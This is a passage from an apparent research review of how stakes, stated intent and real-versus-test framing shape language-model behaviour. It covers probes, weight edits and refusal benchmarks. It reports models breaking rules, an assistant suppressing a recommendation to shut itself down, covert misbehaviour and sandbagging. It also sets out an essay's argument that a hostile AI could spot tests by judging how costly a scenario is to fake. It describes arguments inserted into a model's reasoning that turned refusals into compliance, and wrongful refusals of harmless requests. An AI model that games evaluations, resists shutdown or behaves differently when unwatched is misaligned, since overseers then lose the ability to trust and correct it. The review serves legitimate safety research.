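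On average, the models scored 93.7% for following the professional rule when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low, but the direction of the effect depended on the rule. On honesty with patients, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when the information mattered a great deal and 8.8% when it seemed minor. On medical confidentiality, where the rule was to stay silent, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. In both cases the models seem to have disclosed more as the stakes rose.

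One explanation is that stakes belong to each available option rather than to the whole situation. If silence could lead to serious harm, raising the stakes makes silence more harmful, and a model that weighs harms will speak even when the rule forbids it.

Three of the 12 tested models scored the answers, without being shown which model wrote each one. The average gap was between 9 and 12 points with each judge. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios.

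Higher stakes can also make rule-breaking rarer. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that they could complete by either respecting or violating an ethical constraint. The rate of violations was 70.3% when the consequences were life-threatening harm or major losses, and 88.2% when they were minor fines. Wang and colleagues infer that agents violate constraints more readily when the consequences seem minor. But a grave situation can also make failing at the task more harmful, which would give an agent more reason to violate the constraint. Feedback from the simulated environment had a larger effect than stakes. The rate of violations was 64.1% when the environment responded with outright rejection and 98.7% when it gave only minor warnings.

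Adding consequences to an otherwise unchanged dilemma can also reverse a model's choice. One scenario in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) is about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. When the prompt spelled out the consequences, people's answers shifted moderately, but some models completely reversed their preference.

Some of this sensitivity may have little to do with stakes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) rescaled the payoffs in games between models, which in effect changed only the units and had no consequences for anyone. Grok's rate of cooperation still changed by up to 0.636, and the five models often moved in opposite directions. In experiments with people, even large changes in the real money at stake usually have modest effects. But when *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025)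 varied how scarce resources were in a survival simulation, about 55% of models showed no significant change in how often they broke the rules.

The studies so far mostly vary the size of the consequences. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) also varied whether a forbidden action would work. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments. In one environment, an assistant that chooses which messages a chief executive sees can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and measured how each changed the odds of misconduct, p/(1 − p), where p is the rate of misconduct. Doubling the odds raises the rate from 5% to about 9.5%, or from 50% to about 67%.

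Whether the action would work had only a small effect on behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences and responded more to prominent features of the story. But the cues about whether an action would work were subtler than the descriptions of threats and conflicts, and the researchers don't know whether the models noticed them. If the models did notice them, the result counts somewhat against the idea that they act on a single estimate of expected consequences, because that estimate should fall when an action cannot succeed.

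These experiments show that stakes affect caution, disclosure and rule-breaking. The effects may not carry over to refusal, because none of the experiments varies the stakes of a harmful request that a chatbot can refuse.

### What a test would cost to stage

The stakes of a situation may also help a model tell whether it is being tested. The essay *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* considers a highly capable AI system that has goals opposed to ours, plans ahead and knows roughly how developers test it. Even if such a system could not tell a test from real use by looking for flaws in the scenario, it could estimate how much the situation would cost to fake and whether any evaluator would pay that much.

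A message offering the system control of a country's weapons takes a minute to write, so it is weak evidence of a real opportunity. A company's research records would be much harder to fake, especially if the system can search them freely and everything it finds is consistent. A system that behaved well by default and acted on its own goals only when the evidence was that hard to fake would pass every practical test. The essay concludes that testing before deployment cannot, on its own, rule out such a system, though it does not claim that such systems are likely.

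In terms of probability, the strength of the evidence is a ratio:

P(situation | real use) / P(situation | test)

An opportunity that is hard to stage will rarely appear in tests, which makes the denominator small. But if it almost never arises in real use either, the numerator is small too, and the opportunity may be weak evidence that the situation is real. The essay's answer is that developers build powerful systems to use them for important work, such as AI research, so real opportunities will eventually arise.

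The essay also conjectures, without formal proof, that the gravest situations will usually be the hardest to fake, because important work requires a lot of real information. But higher stakes don't always make a situation harder to fake. A grave temptation can fit in one sentence, while a routine office task may involve thousands of genuine files. The difficulty also depends on who runs the test, since a developer already has its own records. Souly and colleagues, for example, could reuse their own institute's coding sessions.

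Evaluators could respond by giving the system less information. If they did this only in tests, access to information would become a sign of real use. Limiting information in both tests and real use would avoid this problem but make the system less useful, particularly for the most important tasks.

Current models may rely on a much simpler rule, that any grave dilemma is probably a test. That rule would often be right, because grave dilemmas are far more common in tests than in ordinary use. But it conflicts with the test-cost argument in the situations that matter most to that argument, where a model does serious work in a rich, consistent environment. A model that reasons about cost should conclude that such a situation is real, but one that relies on the simpler rule should conclude that it is a test.

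The sabotage transcripts from Souly and colleagues and the original shutdown scenario from Kissane and colleagues fit the simpler rule, since both remained easy to identify despite realistic materials. But both are implausible as well as high-stakes, so their implausibility could explain the results.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran a more controlled study of three Claude 4.5 models, checking their written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Goal conflicts and threats to the model changed the odds of such remarks by a factor of two at most, less than the researchers expected. If the models treated every grave dilemma as a test, the effect would probably be larger. The amount of irrelevant background material, a rough proxy for the effort needed to stage a scenario, had modest effects in two of the models. Whether a forbidden action would work had little effect on behaviour, but it affected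 these remarks about as much as conflicts and threats did.

An experiment that raises the stakes may therefore also make models suspect a test, and either the stakes or the suspicion could explain a change in behaviour. The confidentiality results in *ContextAdapt* are evidence against the explanation that high stakes only made the models suspect a test and follow the rules more closely. In that case, their scores should have risen for confidentiality as well as honesty. The models could still have suspected a test and guessed that the tester wanted disclosure.

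A clearer experiment would vary the stakes independently of the effort needed to stage the scenario. For example, it could present a forged reference for a cashier and one for an anaesthetist, each in a one-line prompt and in a detailed copy of an employer's hiring system, and measure how strongly the model suspects a test in all four cases. If the model follows the simpler rule that high stakes suggest a test, it should be more suspicious of the anaesthetist's letter in both settings. If it considers the effort of staging the scenario, both letters should seem more real in the detailed setting.

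## Intent: what the user means to do with the answer

How much harm an answer does depends partly on who wants it and why. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get into a locked phone could be the owner, who has forgotten her code and wants her photographs back, or her boyfriend, who wants to secretly read her messages. The same answer would help either of them. Researchers call such a request *dual-use*, because the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses.

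The owner and the snooper differ in *purpose*, but the *content harm*, meaning what the answer would let any reader do, is the same. There is also a risk that *someone else misuses the answer*, such as a thief who finds it on a forum where the owner posted it.

| Request | User's purpose | Content harm | Risk that someone else misuses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks the question in private | Harmless | Moderate | Low |
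| The snooper asks it in private | Harmful | Moderate | Low |
| The owner asks it and will post the answer on a forum | Harmless | Moderate | High |
| The snooper asks when the phone shop closes | Harmful | Almost none | Low |

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct label for a request, harmful or harmless, as a function of three things:

H = h(T, I, C)

T is the text, I is the intent, and C is the context, which includes the user's role and authorisation. Schwarz doesn't estimate h, so the formula mainly shows that the text alone doesn't determine the label. It also separates intent from authorisation. For example, a widower who wants the last photographs on his late wife's phone may mean no harm but have no legal right to open it, while an employee who owns his phone may want to get into it to destroy evidence.

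When labelling data, it is easy to confuse a user's purpose with the risk of misuse. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 study of how users perceive refusals, gave a judge model each query with a scenario explaining why the user was asking, and instructed it not to assume any intent beyond what was stated. Yet one of the examples in those instructions labels a user "malicious" for compiling phrases that might provoke people from different cultures, for use on an online platform. The reason given is that someone could misuse the phrases to incite conflict, but a moderator might compile the same list.

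### "I only want to understand"

People often call a request hypothetical to say something about their purpose. "Hypothetically, how would someone get into a locked phone?" still calls for a true answer, but "hypothetically" suggests that the user only wants to understand and won't act on the answer. The chatbot usually can't check this claim about the user, just as it usually can't check "it's my phone".

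Such a claim is evidence if honest users are more likely to make it than dishonest ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 people who ask about the phone are owners and 10 are snoopers, so the odds are 9 to 1 that a user is an owner. If 80% of owners and 40% of snoopers say "it's my phone", then 72 owners and 4 snoopers say it. The claim doubles the odds to 18 to 1, although 4 of the 76 people who make it are lying.

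How reliable the claim is also depends on how the chatbot responds to it. If the chatbot helps only people who say they own the phone, snoopers will learn to say so. Once all 10 do, and owners make the claim as often as before, the odds that someone making it owns the phone fall to 72 to 10, or 7.2 to 1, which is lower than before anybody said anything. A confession is less likely to become unreliable, because an owner has little reason to pretend that she is snooping. A model could therefore reasonably give more weight to an admitted bad purpose than to a declared good one.

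*Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests how models respond when users explain themselves after a refusal. It scripts the user's replies from a fixed set of moves. In one, the user explains a legitimate purpose without asking again. In another, the user rewords the request without adding context. Some moves have no content at all. A model that helps after the explanation but not after the rewording is probably responding to the stated purpose. If it helps after either, persistence may be enough to change its response. The benchmark gives all its users benign purposes, so it counts a change from refusal to safe help as a success, but someone with bad intentions could follow the same script.

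### Testers and their purposes

When an engineer types the phone question to check a new chatbot, intent and evaluation overlap by definition, because the engineer's purpose is to test. If a company secretly compares two versions of its chatbot on the owner's question, the exchange is an evaluation, but she still just wants her photographs. Even if we know that a user is a tester, we may not know whether the test concerns safety or capability, which made a large difference to Qwen3-32B's refusals.

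A test prompt has an *expressed intent*, which its wording conveys, and an actual intent, which is the tester's. The prompts in a benchmark of harmful requests express malicious purposes, but researchers write or collect them to test models. A system that could detect the actual intent behind these prompts would label nearly all of them "testing". A probe for harmful intent trained on such prompts can therefore learn only expressed intent, or something correlated with it.

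Users can also falsely claim to be testing a model to get help with a harmful request. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, inserted arguments that a harmful request was benign into the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the paper's example, the argument is that the user is an authorised safety tester with a defensive purpose. The strongest arguments turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. Opposite arguments, that a benign request would assist harm, made the model refuse all 7 benign requests tried.

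The samples are small, and the example also includes a claim that answering is helpful, so the claim about testing may not be what changed the model's response. The text also appeared as the model's own analysis, which may influence the model more than the same claim from a user.

### Reading harmful intent from activations

Several researchers have trained probes for what they call harmful or malicious intent. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models included base models, chat models, and chat models whose refusal direction others had removed. Each direction came from 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark and 100 ordinary ones from the Alpaca dataset. The test data also included two more harm benchmarks and XSTest, which has 250 harmless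 prompts that look harmful.

The best method had an average AUROC of 0.982. Removing the refusal direction from a chat model changed the score by at most 0.003, which fits earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 79.7% of harmful ones.

Llorente-Saguer removed one surface cue that could have spoiled the experiment. The AdvBench instructions all end with a full stop and the Alpaca ones mostly don't, so a classifier could separate them almost perfectly by punctuation alone. But the two sets also differ in content. A request for malware differs from a request for a recipe no matter who sends it, so the probe may detect harmful content without detecting the user's purpose.

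The direction also depends on how the experimenter extracts it. In the chat models, taking the largest value of each activation across the prompt gave a direction about 73 degrees from the one found at the last token. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the method rather than a unique feature that the model computes.

*Latent Undertow* (2026), which draws on 29 public datasets, uses the term "intent" even more loosely. It classes "user intent" as benign for ordinary requests and malicious for harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, scam messages and prompt injections (instructions planted in a text for the model to follow). But someone who pastes in a scam message may be its intended victim, and someone whose document contains a prompt injection may not know it is there. These labels describe the kind of text in the input more than the user's purpose.

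Schwarz compared pairs of similarly worded requests on the same topic, one asking for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. A pair might contrast deploying malware with analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the 450 pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them all by hand. Schwarz then took probes fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to the pairs.

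On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 to 0.701–0.860. The probes still scored the harmful request higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But the original thresholds, which caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The highest rate, 69 of 70, was for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with altered refusal behaviour.

A probe can order every pair correctly and still filter poorly. Suppose that three harmful requests score 9, 6 and 3, and their harmless partners score 7, 4 and 1. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but a threshold low enough to catch all three, such as 2, also blocks two of the three harmless ones. Some topics score higher than others, and a single threshold can't allow for this. Choosing new thresholds on some of Schwarz's pairs and testing them on others left an average error of 23%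 to 33%.

In the three models where Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs, the probes could tell the two kinds of request apart, so the activations in those models did contain the information needed to do better. However, the probes weren't detecting purpose in the sense of the phone example, because the requests in each pair ask for different actions, as if one asked how to get into the phone and the other how to protect it from intruders. Schwarz states that the labels cover the expressed request and that the user's actual intent is unobserved.

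Other probes also do badly on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracy above 98% on prompts like those in training, but 15 to 99 percentage points lower on other datasets. Some probes got almost every label wrong. The paper attributes the drops to superficial patterns in the training prompts.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes fitted to base models had similar AUROCs on two later versions of each model, although the direction for harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The probes transferred less well between datasets. They clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

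A stricter study would ask the phone question in identical words after many different statements of purpose. It would also need to vary the wording of each purpose, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting words such as "girlfriend".

### Keeping the task fixed

The closest existing design measures behaviour rather than activations. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each about a single task. Each set has a benign version, a malicious version, a dual-use version that leaves the purpose unclear, and four rewordings of the dual-use version. For each dual-use prompt, a model also recorded a plausible benign use and a misuse risk, so the dataset treats the risk of misuse separately from the expressed intent.

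Uppaal and colleagues scored 20 models on *mean safety*, the share of all answers that were safe, and *triplet safety*, the share of sets in which the answers to the benign, dual-use and malicious versions of a request were all safe. A model that gives three unsafe answers across three sets has a mean safety of 6/9, or 67%. Its triplet safety is also 67% if all three unsafe answers are in one set, but zero if there is one in each set. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

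A model could get perfect safety scores by refusing everything. The researchers therefore also measured *utility*, which is the helpfulness of an answer if it is safe and zero if it isn't. GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility, at 0.56 out of 1, and the average across models was 0.42. When models gave safe answers to both the benign and dual-use versions, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower on utility. Most of the loss in utility on dual-use prompts came from unsafe answers.

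The results also apply to users who say they only want to understand. Models were less consistently safe when explaining something than when planning a procedure. General answers on the original topic were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions, because they could still reveal weak points. Models did better when they recast the request as a safer task and helped with that in detail. For the phone, a model might help the user prove ownership to the manufacturer.

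This comes close to isolating purpose. Four human annotators agreed that the versions in a set shared an underlying topic, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that they were equally specific. But the wording has to change to express a different purpose, and two prompts on one topic can still call for slightly different answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers and was one of the models tested.

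### The severity ladder

Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal rises with the severity of the user's intent. The experiment used five levels of increasingly severe intent and was meant to keep the form of the request as constant as possible across them. The middle column below paraphrases the paper's illustrative examples. The last column gives alternative examples in which the question about the phone stays the same.

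| Level | Example from the paper | The same phone question, asked in order to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set a monthly budget | Get back into one's own phone |
| 2 | Move money between one's own accounts to avoid a fee | Save photographs from a late parent's phone |
| 3 | Keep cash deposits below the reporting threshold | Check a teenager's messages without telling her |
| 4 | Hide business income from the tax authority | Read a partner's messages |
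| 5 | Launder the proceeds of an illegal sale | Find material for blackmail |

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's refusals hardly followed severity. It refused 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17% of the rule-breaking requests at the five levels, and none of the benign comparison requests. In a separate test, it refused 62% of a standard set of harmful requests, so it does refuse when a request contains the right cues. Reblitz-Richardson argues that its refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and only a little on the broader moral information in its activations.

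The flat ladder is weak evidence for this by itself. A rate of 0.17 looks like one refusal in six, and the 30 pairs of ladder prompts mentioned elsewhere in the paper would give six per level. If so, the whole pattern consists of three refusals. The 95% interval for one refusal in six runs from about 3% to 56%, so the experiment could have missed a substantial rise.

Other models behaved differently. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9 of 10 requests in its baseline test. Reblitz-Richardson describes its refusals as following intent and gives levels 3 to 5 as the useful range for experiments. For GPT-OSS-20B, only 5.6% of the rule-breaking requests had intermediate refusal rates, and the model refused the rest either almost always or almost never. Whether refusal follows severity therefore seems to depend on the model.

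None of these results isolates the effect of purpose, because the requested task also changes from level to level. A monthly budget would not help someone launder money, so a request with that purpose asks for something else. If Llama refuses more at level 5 than at level 3, it could be responding to the worse purpose, the more harmful content or just the word "launder". The phone version would remove the difference in content, but the statements of purpose would still use different words.

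### Stating the intent before judging the request

A model that refuses because of an alarming word might do better if it first had to work out what the user wants. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) trained three models to write down the intent behind an instruction before answering. The training data for the two open models contained 100 disguised harmful instructions, each with another model's description of its real intent, and 500 benign instructions with their intents.

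The training reduced wrongful refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. In one prompt, the user asks how to "smash" an exam, and the trained model inferred that the user wanted to do well. Ordinary safety training, which taught models to give safe responses to harmful requests, substantially increased wrongful refusals. The new training also made disguised requests less successful, cutting one automated attack's success rate on Llama from 88% to 19%.

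The benign examples may explain part of the improvement. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama on only those examples, wrongful refusals were also low, though the model became much easier to misuse. XSTest is also a limited test of whether a model understands purpose. Its prompts, such as those about smashing an exam, are harmless whoever asks them, so a model only needs to understand their content. Schwarz's probes rarely blocked XSTest prompts, even at the thresholds that blocked most of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs.

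Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts. For 1,275 prompts that were difficult for an earlier classifier, they asked people to describe the user's intent in one sentence and then judge whether the prompt was harmful. Training Llama-3.1-8B to write the intent and then the label worked better than training it to write only the label.

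The paper's best classifier was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded both the correct label and an intent that matched the human description. Its average F1 on five benchmarks was 0.836, compared with 0.818 without the reward for intent. F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat, which contains real users' conversations. It fell slightly on two of the other benchmarks.

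Since F1 also reflects missed harmful prompts, these gains alone don't show that wrongful refusals fell. A separate error analysis gives more direct evidence: the classifier trained with reinforcement learning correctly labelled 71 ToxicChat prompts that a simpler intent-trained classifier had wrongly flagged. In six of these cases, the two classifiers described the intent in similar words but gave opposite labels. The simpler one had apparently described a harmless purpose and then flagged the prompt because of its vocabulary, so stating the intent doesn't guarantee that the label will follow from it.

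The human descriptions of intent are also guesses, because the annotators saw only the prompt. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the snooper writes that he has forgotten the code to his own phone, a careful annotator will record that he wants to unlock his own phone, and a classifier trained on that description will learn to treat such claims as true.

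## What a single real-versus-hypothetical contrast measures

Adding a sentence such as "I train recruiters" to a request mostly changes its apparent intent. Experiments on whether models treat requests as real usually change more than that. They replace a real name with an obviously invented one, which can affect all five variables at once. Abdelnabi and Salem ran an experiment of this kind in 2025, and some of its results are hard to explain with a single "realness" variable.

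### The prompts and the judge

The researchers built 2,587 pairs of prompts from harmful instructions about phishing, propaganda, hate speech and similar topics. In one pair, the user asks for a social media post claiming without evidence that vaccines contain harmful substances. The real version names a health forum with a believable address, while the hypothetical version puts the forum on a "mockplatform" site ending in ".example". The researchers never state in a prompt that it is a test, so any remark about testing is the model's own reaction.

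They gave these prompts to three open reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters each: QwQ, Qwen3 and Distill-Qwen. A judge model then read the reasoning and gave two labels, each Yes, Maybe or No. *Evaluation awareness* meant that the model reasoned about whether the user intended to test it. *Scenario recognition* meant that the model treated the task as a simulation without real consequences. The judge also copied the passages that supported each label. For a No, it copied a passage in which the model simply worked on the task.

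The two labels overlap more than they should under these definitions. For scenario recognition, the judge is told to check mainly whether the model noticed or wondered if the user was running a test, which is almost the definition of evaluation awareness. The scenario recognition label therefore covers evaluation and intent as well as fictionality and consequences, which it is meant to cover.

The published examples differ in tone. Several passages labelled as evaluation awareness include a decision to refuse, such as a reminder to "stay firm". A passage labelled as scenario recognition contains the argument that writing for the blog is safe because the blog is fake. The two kinds of reasoning could easily have opposite effects on compliance.

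### Training the probe

Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe using passages labelled Yes or Maybe for evaluation awareness as positive examples, and took negative examples from outputs labelled No for both evaluation awareness and scenario recognition. They excluded passages that showed only scenario recognition. They say they based the positive class on evaluation awareness because the judge labelled it more consistently.

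With this choice, the probe never had to distinguish "this is a test" from "this is only a simulation". A positive passage could contain both thoughts and a negative passage contained neither, so the probe could use either one to tell the groups apart.

The researchers averaged the model's activations over each passage and trained a linear classifier, or probe, at every layer. On passages from unseen prompts, the best layers reached 95.4% accuracy for QwQ, 95.1% for Qwen3 and 92.7% for Distill-Qwen. Accuracy in QwQ was only about 71% when they used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Much of the probe's success therefore depends on the model's sentences about testing. In a reasoning trace the researchers show token by token, the probe consistently flags words like "testing". A classifier that only counted words might have done nearly as well,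 but the May 2025 version of the paper doesn't compare the probe with one.

The fake names were a fairly weak cause of talk about tests in the models' reasoning. In Qwen3, 53.1% of the positive examples came from hypothetical prompts, compared with 46.5% of the negative ones. The odds of a positive label were about 1.3 times as high for hypothetical prompts as for real ones in Qwen3, 2.1 times in QwQ and 2.4 times in Distill-Qwen. So the experiment contains two different contrasts, one between real and fake names and one between reasoning with and without talk of tests.

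The second contrast has its own confound. Qwen3 carried out the request in 14.5% of the positive examples and 46.1% of the negative ones. The researchers believe the negative examples involved less harmful tasks. If so, the probe's direction may partly represent harmfulness or an upcoming refusal. Some negative passages call the request unethical, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

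### Editing the weights

The researchers next used the probe's direction, m, to edit the models' weights. Each layer of a language model contains many neurons, and each neuron multiplies the incoming activations x by its own row of weights, w. Across all layers, the researchers found the 800 rows that pointed most nearly in the direction of m, and added a multiple of m to each:

w → w + αm

The neuron's input then changes from w·x to w·x + α(m·x), so the edit has the most effect on tokens that already look like talk of a test. If m·x is 10, α = 0.07 adds 0.7 to the input and α = −0.35 subtracts 3.5. The researchers limited α to this range, so an edit to suppress awareness could be up to five times as strong as one to increase it.

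The edits changed the models' written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of outputs with each label on trigger prompts kept out of training.

| Model | Evaluation awareness: suppressed / unedited / increased | Scenario recognition: suppressed / unedited / increased |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 0.8 / 17.7 / 57.9 | 7.3 / 32.0 / 71.2 |
| Qwen3 | 6.2 / 22.9 / 44.7 | 23.1 / 31.0 / 42.4 |
| Distill-Qwen | 0.9 / 11.7 / 27.9 | 10.0 / 21.5 / 55.4 |

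Scenario recognition changed along with evaluation awareness in all three models, although the researchers had not selected for it. It rose about twice as much as evaluation awareness in Distill-Qwen (by 33.9 percentage points) and about half as much in Qwen3, so the same procedure produced different mixtures of the two in different models. Some of the joint change may come from the judge's overlapping instructions, since a single sentence about testing could receive both labels.

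Abdelnabi and Salem acknowledge that the two kinds of reasoning often occur together, even within a sentence, and that evaluation awareness has subtypes, such as suspecting a safety test or a capability test. They call for probes and interventions that can separate them. In a post about the work, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, they add that a model may comply because it infers that its capability is being tested, or scrutinise the request more because it infers that its alignment is being tested.

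### Forged transcripts from Stanford and Test University

On the trigger prompts and HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, steering did not significantly change how often the judge thought a model had carried out the task. The researchers suspected that partial compliance was hard to judge, so they made a second dataset of 150 pairs in which the model either calls a software tool or returns an empty result. They counted any non-empty call as execution.

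One pair asks for a fake academic transcript with perfect grades, from either Stanford University or Test University. Changing the name affects several things.

| Variable | Stanford University | Test University |
|---|---|---|
| Fictionality | The transcript would pass as a real document | It would look like a sample |
| Plausibility | The university exists | It almost certainly doesn't |
| Evaluation | The name contains no test cue | The name contains the word "Test" |
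| Stakes | An employer could hire an unqualified person | Few employers would accept it |
| Intent | The user probably wants to cheat | The user may be trying out the tool |

The printed example repeats a word in "Test University University", which may suggest that the prompt was generated automatically. These are the percentages of tasks that each model carried out.

| Model | Real: suppressed | Real: unedited | Real: increased | Hypothetical: suppressed | Hypothetical: unedited | Hypothetical: increased |
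|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 28.8 | 36.2 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 | 41.8 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 68.0 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen | 9.4 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 20.8 | 40.2 |

The unedited models all carried out hypothetical tasks more often than real ones, but the comparison doesn't show why. They may do so because the fake name means that nobody will be deceived, which is a sensible policy. But they may instead do so because the prompt looks like a test, which is worrying because a real user could exploit that by adding the word "test".

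If suspicion of a test caused the difference between real and hypothetical tasks, the edits that suppress this suspicion should remove the difference. In QwQ, the edit almost eliminated remarks about evaluation on the trigger prompts but narrowed the gap only from 33.5 to 24.2 percentage points. The gap narrowed from 8.8 to 6.0 points in Distill-Qwen and widened from 17.4 to 26.2 in Qwen3. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from something other than stated suspicion, perhaps the absence of victims, though unstated suspicion might still contribute.

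Counting tool calls is objective, but it treats quite different outputs as equivalent. When asked to fabricate a product endorsement from the actor Dwayne Johnson, unedited Qwen3 wrote one and added a note calling it fictional, to make clear that it was a hypothetical example. This still counts as executing a harmful task with a real name. The note gives little protection, though, because a user could easily delete it.

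*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a revised version of the paper, also examines whether models conform to stereotypes. It again reports effects that differ between models in size and direction.

### Why Qwen3 is difficult to explain

Suppressing awareness raised Qwen3's execution of real tasks from 20.1% to 41.8%, which suggests that awareness had been making it refuse. If so, increasing awareness should have lowered execution, but the rate was 22.2%.

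On the trigger prompts, suppression lowered the rate of evaluation awareness by 16.7 percentage points, and the opposite edit raised it by 21.8. If each point of awareness had the same effect on execution, execution of both real and hypothetical tasks should have fallen to zero under the second edit. A single variable with a constant effect can't account for this result.

A single variable with an unsteady effect might produce these results. With about 150 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two rates near 20% is roughly 9 points, so the rise from 20.1% to 22.2% could be chance. The lack of a fall still needs explaining. Perhaps unedited Qwen3 already treats a task as a possible test whenever doing so would make it refuse, so strengthening that tendency changes nothing.

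Another possibility is that the edit changed what kind of test Qwen3 suspected. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered the same model towards awareness with a different vector, wording about capability tests replaced much of the wording about safety tests. If the model's compliance after each kind of wording had stayed the same, the new proportions would have raised compliance across the two groups from about 38% to 49%. In the forged-document tasks, extra suspicion of a capability test might have cancelled the effect of extra suspicion of a safety test. Zhuang and Aranguri caution that steering also changes which runs mention a test at all, so the new proportions don't show that steering changed the model's view of any particular request.

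An example from Abdelnabi and Salem fits this explanation. They asked Qwen3 for a negative news article about a healthcare company, containing unverified allegations. The unedited model's reasoning raised the possibility that the user was testing its boundaries, and it refused. With awareness suppressed, its reasoning placed responsibility on the user, and it wrote the article. With awareness increased, its reasoning included a plan to "create a fictional scenario", and it wrote an article with placeholders and a note that this was only a test. The model complied after both edits, but it seemed to treat the request as ordinary work in the first case and as an exercise in the second. In another example with increased awareness, about fake witness statements, its reasoning mentions role-play and then a test of whether it can follow directions. Abdelnabi and Salem chose these examples as illustrations,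 so the examples don't show how common such reasoning is.

### Side effects of the edit

The rise in Qwen3's execution might also be unrelated to awareness. The suppressing edit could be much stronger than the other edit, and strong edits can damage a model. Abdelnabi and Salem checked that the edits changed the models' remarks on HarmBench as well as on their own prompts, but the May 2025 version of their paper reports no comparable edits along random directions and no tests of general ability after editing. Either control would help show whether the increase was specific to the probe's direction.

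Crude damage from the edit is unlikely to explain why Qwen3 called the tool more often, because a model that wrote gibberish or nothing would usually fail to call it and would count as refusing. A more selective side effect is more plausible. The probe's positive examples came disproportionately from requests that the models didn't carry out, and this imbalance was largest in Qwen3, at 31.6 percentage points, compared with 22.4 in QwQ and 13.0 in Distill-Qwen. If the probe's direction partly represents refusal, subtracting it would make a model refuse less, as Arditi and colleagues found when they erased a refusal direction.

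The other results don't fit this explanation well. Adding such a direction should have made Qwen3 refuse more, and it didn't, though that edit may have been too weak. The other two models carried out fewer tasks after suppression, with a drop of 16.7 percentage points on hypothetical tasks in QwQ, so the side effect would have to be specific to Qwen3.

Independent evidence suggests that remarks about tests have little effect on Qwen3's answers. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* inserted such remarks into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B, or removed them, and the distribution of answers changed only slightly across four benchmarks. If that also holds for the forged-document tasks, the suppressing edit must have changed more than the remarks. It might have reduced unverbalised awareness or affected something unrelated.

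Other models seem more sensitive. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes work with OpenAI in which removing evaluation-aware reasoning increased covert misbehaviour and inserting such reasoning reduced it. He notes that the effect was clear but incomplete, possibly because a model can remain aware of the evaluation after the visible text is removed.

A separate experiment, *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, used a control that would help here. It tested whether a direction for evaluation causes sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, and compared steering along that direction with steering along 24 random directions to check whether the effect was larger than chance would produce. Steering from one extreme to the other changed accuracy by only 1.77 percentage points, short of the 5 points the experimenter had specified in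 advance, and the effect was not statistically distinguishable from chance (p = 0.20).

### The difference in means is a weighted sum

Mixed directions can arise from any contrast in which several variables change together. Suppose each variable contributes to a model's activations along a direction of its own, and that the contributions add up:

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + z₄d₄ + z₅d₅ + noise

Here h is the activation for a prompt, b is a baseline that all prompts share, d₁ to d₅ are the five directions, and z₁ to z₅ are the strengths of the five variables in that prompt. An experimenter averages h over the hypothetical prompts, averages it over the real ones, and subtracts. The baseline cancels, and with enough prompts the noise nearly does too. This leaves

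v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + Δ₃d₃ + Δ₄d₄ + Δ₅d₅

where each Δ is an *imbalance*, the average strength of that variable in the hypothetical prompts minus its average in the real ones. If 95% of the hypothetical prompts are fiction and 5% of the real ones are, the imbalance for fiction is 0.9.

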